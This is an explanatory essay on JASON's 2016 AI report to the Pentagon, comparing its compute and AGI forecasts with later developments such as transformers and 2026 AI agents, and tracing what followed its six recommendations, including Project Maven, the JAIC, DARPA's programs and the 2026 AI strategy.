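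Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter, told Motherboard that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. That was the defensible part of the panel's position, and in 2016 the case for it was strong. No machine could hold a useful conversation on an arbitrary subject. The researchers in the 2016 survey, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and only a 10 percent chance within nine. Almost three years after JASON's report, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still stated that experts generally expected general AI to take "many decades".

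### Two weeks on sixteen chips

The panel's larger mistake was about scale. It calculated the number of operations needed to train a network by multiplying 10⁶ to 10⁸ training examples by about 10³ passes through them and 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ operations per example. This gives 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. The panel said designers in 2016 kept their networks small enough to train in two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. At its figure of 10¹³ operations a second for each processor, 16 processors running at full speed for two weeks perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

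The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 500,000 times the top of the panel's range, and sixteen of the panel's chips would need about 100,000 years to perform that many operations.

The panel had most of the information it needed to predict this. It knew that larger networks and larger data sets gave better accuracy, and that available hardware was the main limit on both. It reported that Baidu had spread training over 128 processors with almost no loss of efficiency. But it thought growth would come mainly from better chips and better designs. It expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to improve energy efficiency by only about 20 percent. It did not consider what would happen if companies bought far more chips.

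They had little reason to do so until someone found a kind of network that could use them. For language, the panel described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. After word t, the summary is s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new word. Each step has to wait for the one before, which wastes hardware built to do thousands of calculations at once. The summary also has to hold everything the network may need later.

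In June 2017, five months after the report, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. A transformer has no running summary. For each word i it computes three lists of numbers from learned weights: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query roughly represents what the word is looking for, and the key what it offers to other words. The network compares the query of word i with the key of every word j it may look at:

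score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the lists. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and replaces the representation of word i with the weighted average of the values vⱼ. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" can in this way draw directly on "trophy". During training, the computer can do this for all the words in a passage at the same time. JASON's hardware chapter does have a section on "attention networks", but it is about saving effort by ignoring empty parts of an image.

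Developers then trained transformers on ever more text to predict the next word, a method the panel had described for recurrent networks. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This undercut the panel's first answer to the sponsor, because a single network could now do many tasks that nobody had trained it for separately. GPT-3 came from deep learning rather than the cognitive architectures that several briefers had presented as the route to general intelligence.

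### AI in 2026 and the question of AGI

Even experts who expected faster progress than JASON often underestimated its pace. In the 2016 survey, researchers thought it would take about 43 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 the estimate for solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. Three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

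Results on everyday research work are more mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

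Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Peter Norvig, one of JASON's briefers, argued with Blaise Agüera y Arcas in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the leading language models already qualified. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was general-purpose despite its many flaws. Most forecasters use a stricter standard. FutureSearch defines AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. The panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were still predicting in 2026 when AGI would arrive. Some researchers doubt that current methods can produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent thought that scaling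 up those methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, though the survey predates the results of 2026.

AGI, as JASON defined it, has not arrived. Agents fail at more than half of the research tasks in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour range, so they cannot do every intellectual task a person can. They may work towards a goal for days, but a person usually sets that goal.

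## What the report recommended and what the Pentagon did next

JASON made six recommendations to the Defense Department's senior leaders, based on its judgments about deep learning and AGI. Over the next two years, the Pentagon started a project to analyze drone video with AI, opened a central AI office and wrote an AI strategy. Some of these steps closely resemble the panel's advice, but no known public document credits JASON with any of them, and most had other causes that are easier to trace.

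### The six recommendations

The panel first advised the department to track and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI through its basic research budget, with program officers who knew the field. Knowledgeable staff would also make the department a "smart buyer" of commercial systems. JASON did not want all the money to go to deep learning, because it thought large Bayesian models were especially fruitful for defense.

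The second recommendation was to help build a discipline of AI engineering, with particular attention to the "ilities". The third was to keep the department's AGI research "modest", because the area was not advancing rapidly. The panel thought using AI to augment people was much more promising and deserved significant support.

The next two recommendations concerned data and computing power. JASON wanted the department to organize and label the large data sets that only the military has, and to save operational data for research wherever possible. It also wanted a central service to give researchers inside and outside the department labeled data and access to many graphics processors. JASON modeled this service on MOSIS, which DARPA set up in 1981 to put many researchers' chip designs on a single wafer so that they could split the manufacturing cost. A shared facility would have let a university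 group or an Army laboratory do some of the frontier research that only large organizations could still afford.

Finally, the panel advised the department to look for uses of AI in embedded devices, which are small computers built into equipment such as cameras. Running a trained network takes far less computing than training it, and designers were learning to shrink networks drastically. JASON cited a 470-kilobyte compressed network that did about as well as the 240-megabyte AlexNet. The panel said the department should consider paying for special chips if it found promising uses.

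The recommendations had no budget, deadline or responsible office, and "modest" could mean almost any sum. The panel found that most AI models need periodic retraining and that the Pentagon's purchasing system "must cope with this", but no recommendation deals with purchasing, probably because the study covered only basic research. The panel also did not propose a central office to put AI into operation, like the one the Pentagon created in 2018.

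### Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

On 26 April 2017, three months after JASON's report came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven. The military had more than 11,000 drones, and according to a Pentagon source quoted by the Congressional Research Service, each recorded the equivalent of more than three football seasons of high-definition video a day. Analysts spent hours searching the footage for hostile activity. Maven's team had people label images from the video, trained computer-vision systems on the labeled images, and used the systems in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

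Maven did several things that JASON had recommended. It used the military's own data, which people had labeled, and it helped analysts instead of replacing them. But its purpose was to get existing technology into use quickly, whereas JASON had wanted labeled data for research.

Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) on 27 June 2018. It ran its own projects on pressing military problems, and other parts of the Department of Defense had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. In its public summary of the 2018 AI strategy, the department gave the center "an emphasis on near-term execution and AI adoption" and left longer-term research to DARPA and the military laboratories.

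For fiscal 2020, the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* (2019) requested $208.8 million under "operational systems development". The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019) requested $221.2 million for Maven under "management support". Neither sum came from the basic research budget that JASON had studied.

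The American Institute of Physics reported that funding for Basic Research Initiatives, the basic research account closest to the study's sponsor, fell by 40 percent to $41 million in fiscal 2018. The Pentagon's Basic Research Office runs the account. The cut does not show that the department rejected JASON's advice, since the account also pays for social science and fellowships, and Congress had enlarged it in earlier years. In that year's budget justification, *Basic Research Initiatives* (2017), the Office of the Secretary of Defense said that workshops with leading researchers had informed its choice of topics.

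It is hard to tell whether the department's AI research grew overall. The Congressional Research Service put unclassified AI spending at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and $927 million in fiscal 2020, but it also quoted an estimate of $2.4 billion for 2017. It explained that most AI research had no separate budget line and that the government had no official definition of AI. In section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense a year to define AI.

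### Shared resources and reliable systems

The 2018 strategy comes closest to JASON's wording. In it, the department promised a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services, and gave the JAIC the job of building it. This resembles JASON's central service, which was meant for researchers who could not afford enough processors. The department, however, expected the best ideas to come from troops and staff far from any laboratory, and wanted them to be able to build and test AI tools themselves.

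The department also promised to fund research on robust and explainable AI and on new testing methods, but progress was slow. Congress and the JAIC's director asked the RAND Corporation to assess the department's readiness. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) reported that data were often missing or hard to use, that existing testing methods could not ensure the safety of AI systems, and that the JAIC lacked the authority and resources for its job. They recommended setting a testing budget for every AI project and releasing some military data sets to outside researchers. The department would have needed this advice much less if it had already carried out JASON's second and fourth recommendations.

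DARPA came closer to what JASON wanted because it is a research agency. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than 20 programs worth $2 billion over several years. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018) had already attributed a budget increase for fiscal 2019 to new programs in AI and human-machine collaboration. Congress then added $25 million for AI research, according to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019).

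DARPA's explainable AI program, aimed at making learned systems produce explanations for their answers, fits JASON's concerns especially well, but DARPA had asked for proposals in August 2016, five months before JASON published its report. In 2018, DARPA also announced its Machine Common Sense program to address what it saw as a main barrier between narrow AI and more general systems.

### Credit, citation and resemblance

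No document has come to light that credits JASON with any of these steps. Such a credit would be good evidence that the panel influenced them, whereas a citation of the report or a step that resembles its advice would not. The public summary of the 2018 strategy does not mention JASON, but the full strategy is classified and could credit the panel.

In January 2017, a Defense Department spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read and "carefully considered" all JASON reports when deciding on research and future programs. This is the nearest thing to an acknowledgment from the department. Someone there probably read the AI study, but the spokesperson was describing JASON's work in general and did not mention any specific decision.

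The Congressional Research Service cited the report in a 2019 edition of one of its publications, in a footnote that lists MITRE as the author. The footnote supports a warning about "technical debt", the risk that builds up when a military fields many AI systems that are safe enough individually but interact badly. So an analyst who advised Congress used JASON's work on reliability, but the citation came after Maven and the JAIC had started and does not concern the six recommendations.

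| JASON's advice | What followed | Tie to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Track and fund the fastest-moving areas, with expert staff | DARPA's AI Next campaign | Resemblance |
| Build a discipline of AI engineering | Promises of research on robust AI and testing, but Tarraf and colleagues still found testing inadequate | Resemblance; the Congressional Research Service cites the report on a related risk |
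| Keep AGI research modest and favor human augmentation | No large public AGI program; the 2018 strategy gave priority to systems that help personnel | Resemblance |
| Label and keep mission data | Maven's labeled drone video; the JAIC's plans for shared data | Resemblance, mainly for operations |
| Give researchers shared data and processors | The "common foundation" | Resemblance, for different users |
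| Survey embedded devices for uses of AI | DARPA research on specialized chips; no known survey | Weak resemblance |

Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that the department needed trustworthy algorithms that required less data, according to Breaking Defense's *Show Me The Data*. JASON had made both points, but so had many people in the field by then.

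### Other causes

The Third Offset Strategy probably explains much of the similarity, including the shared preference for machines that assist people. The JASON study came out of that strategy, and Work, the strategy's leading advocate in the Pentagon, signed the order for Maven.

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, had also advised the Pentagon on AI before JASON's report. In October 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter accepted its advice to invest more in machine learning, partly through prize competitions and a "virtual center of excellence". That center was closer to the JAIC than anything JASON proposed, though it was not a blueprint for it. The board also had more direct access to the Secretary than JASON, which reported to a research office.

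Competition with China fits the timing of the JAIC better than that of Maven. The Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, three months after Maven began. By the next year, Pentagon statements often mentioned competition with China. The department cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason for its AI strategy, and Air & Space Forces Magazine linked the JAIC's launch to the National Defense Strategy's prediction that AI would change the nature of war. Porter warned Congress that the United States risked losing its lead to China. JASON's report contains no comparable argument about urgency.

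Aftergood, who considered JASON's advisory reports "often influential", told Motherboard that they serve officials as a reality check. The AI study could plausibly have mattered in this way. The sponsor had asked for a science of general machine intelligence, and the panel advised against spending much on one. If the advice persuaded anyone, it helped keep the department from starting a large AGI program, which would leave few traces. But the department might well have avoided such a program anyway, since few experts expected quick results.

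There is better evidence that other JASON work had influence. In 1967, four members argued that using tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia would be disastrous. The defense consultant Seymour Deitchman recalled that, as far as he knew, talk of using them in the war stopped after that. Nobody involved in Maven or the JAIC is known to have said anything similar about the AI report.

A change of personnel may have reduced the report's influence. Stephen Welby, the study's sponsor, left office in January 2017, the month the report appeared. In 2018 the department replaced his former office with a more senior one under Michael Griffin, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Griffin's office oversaw the AI strategy. A year later it dropped JASON, which gives little reason to think it had relied much on the panel's advice.

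### From the JAIC to the 2026 strategy

The JAIC lasted less than four years. In 2022 the department merged it with its digital service and its data office to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which at first reported to the deputy secretary. Most of Maven went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. In August 2025 the department put the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the successor to JASON's old sponsor.

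In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration was by then calling the Department of War. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, set up seven leading projects, and wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also calls for wider access to data and computing power, which JASON would have welcomed. But JASON had thought that unreliability might keep deep learning out of some weapons, whereas Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

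Congress has departed further from JASON's position on AGI. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

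A committee at that level is hard to reconcile with the panel's view that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defense. It does not strictly contradict the third recommendation, which was about research money, because the law does not fund an AGI research program. But JASON had argued for modest spending mainly on the grounds that AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area". Once that was no longer true, the argument was much weaker, and JASON had not said what the department should do then.

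### JASON loses its contract

After the AI study, the Department of Health and Human Services asked JASON how AI would change medicine, and the panel reported in December 2017 (Federation of American Scientists, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*). Such requests depended on a Pentagon contract with MITRE, a five-year framework under which any government agency could order a study (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

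The contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019, and the department had been taking bids for a new one. On 28 March it canceled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies with no way to commission work. The news became public in April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. An official who described the contract to Aftergood did not know why the department made the decision, Griffin's office refused to discuss it, and nothing connects it with the AI report.

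The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons and had JASON studies under way, moved within weeks to take over the contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reported that the Pentagon still requested no money for the group in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for overhead. By December 2020 the Pentagon was planning to seek bids to administer JASON again, and it later resumed its sponsorship.

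JASON later studied the unexplained illnesses among American diplomats known as Havana syndrome, and in March 2024 the National Science Foundation released JASON's report *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*. It is unclear whether the group is still active at the end of 2026. Most of its work is classified or restricted, so a lack of recent public reports would not show that it had stopped.
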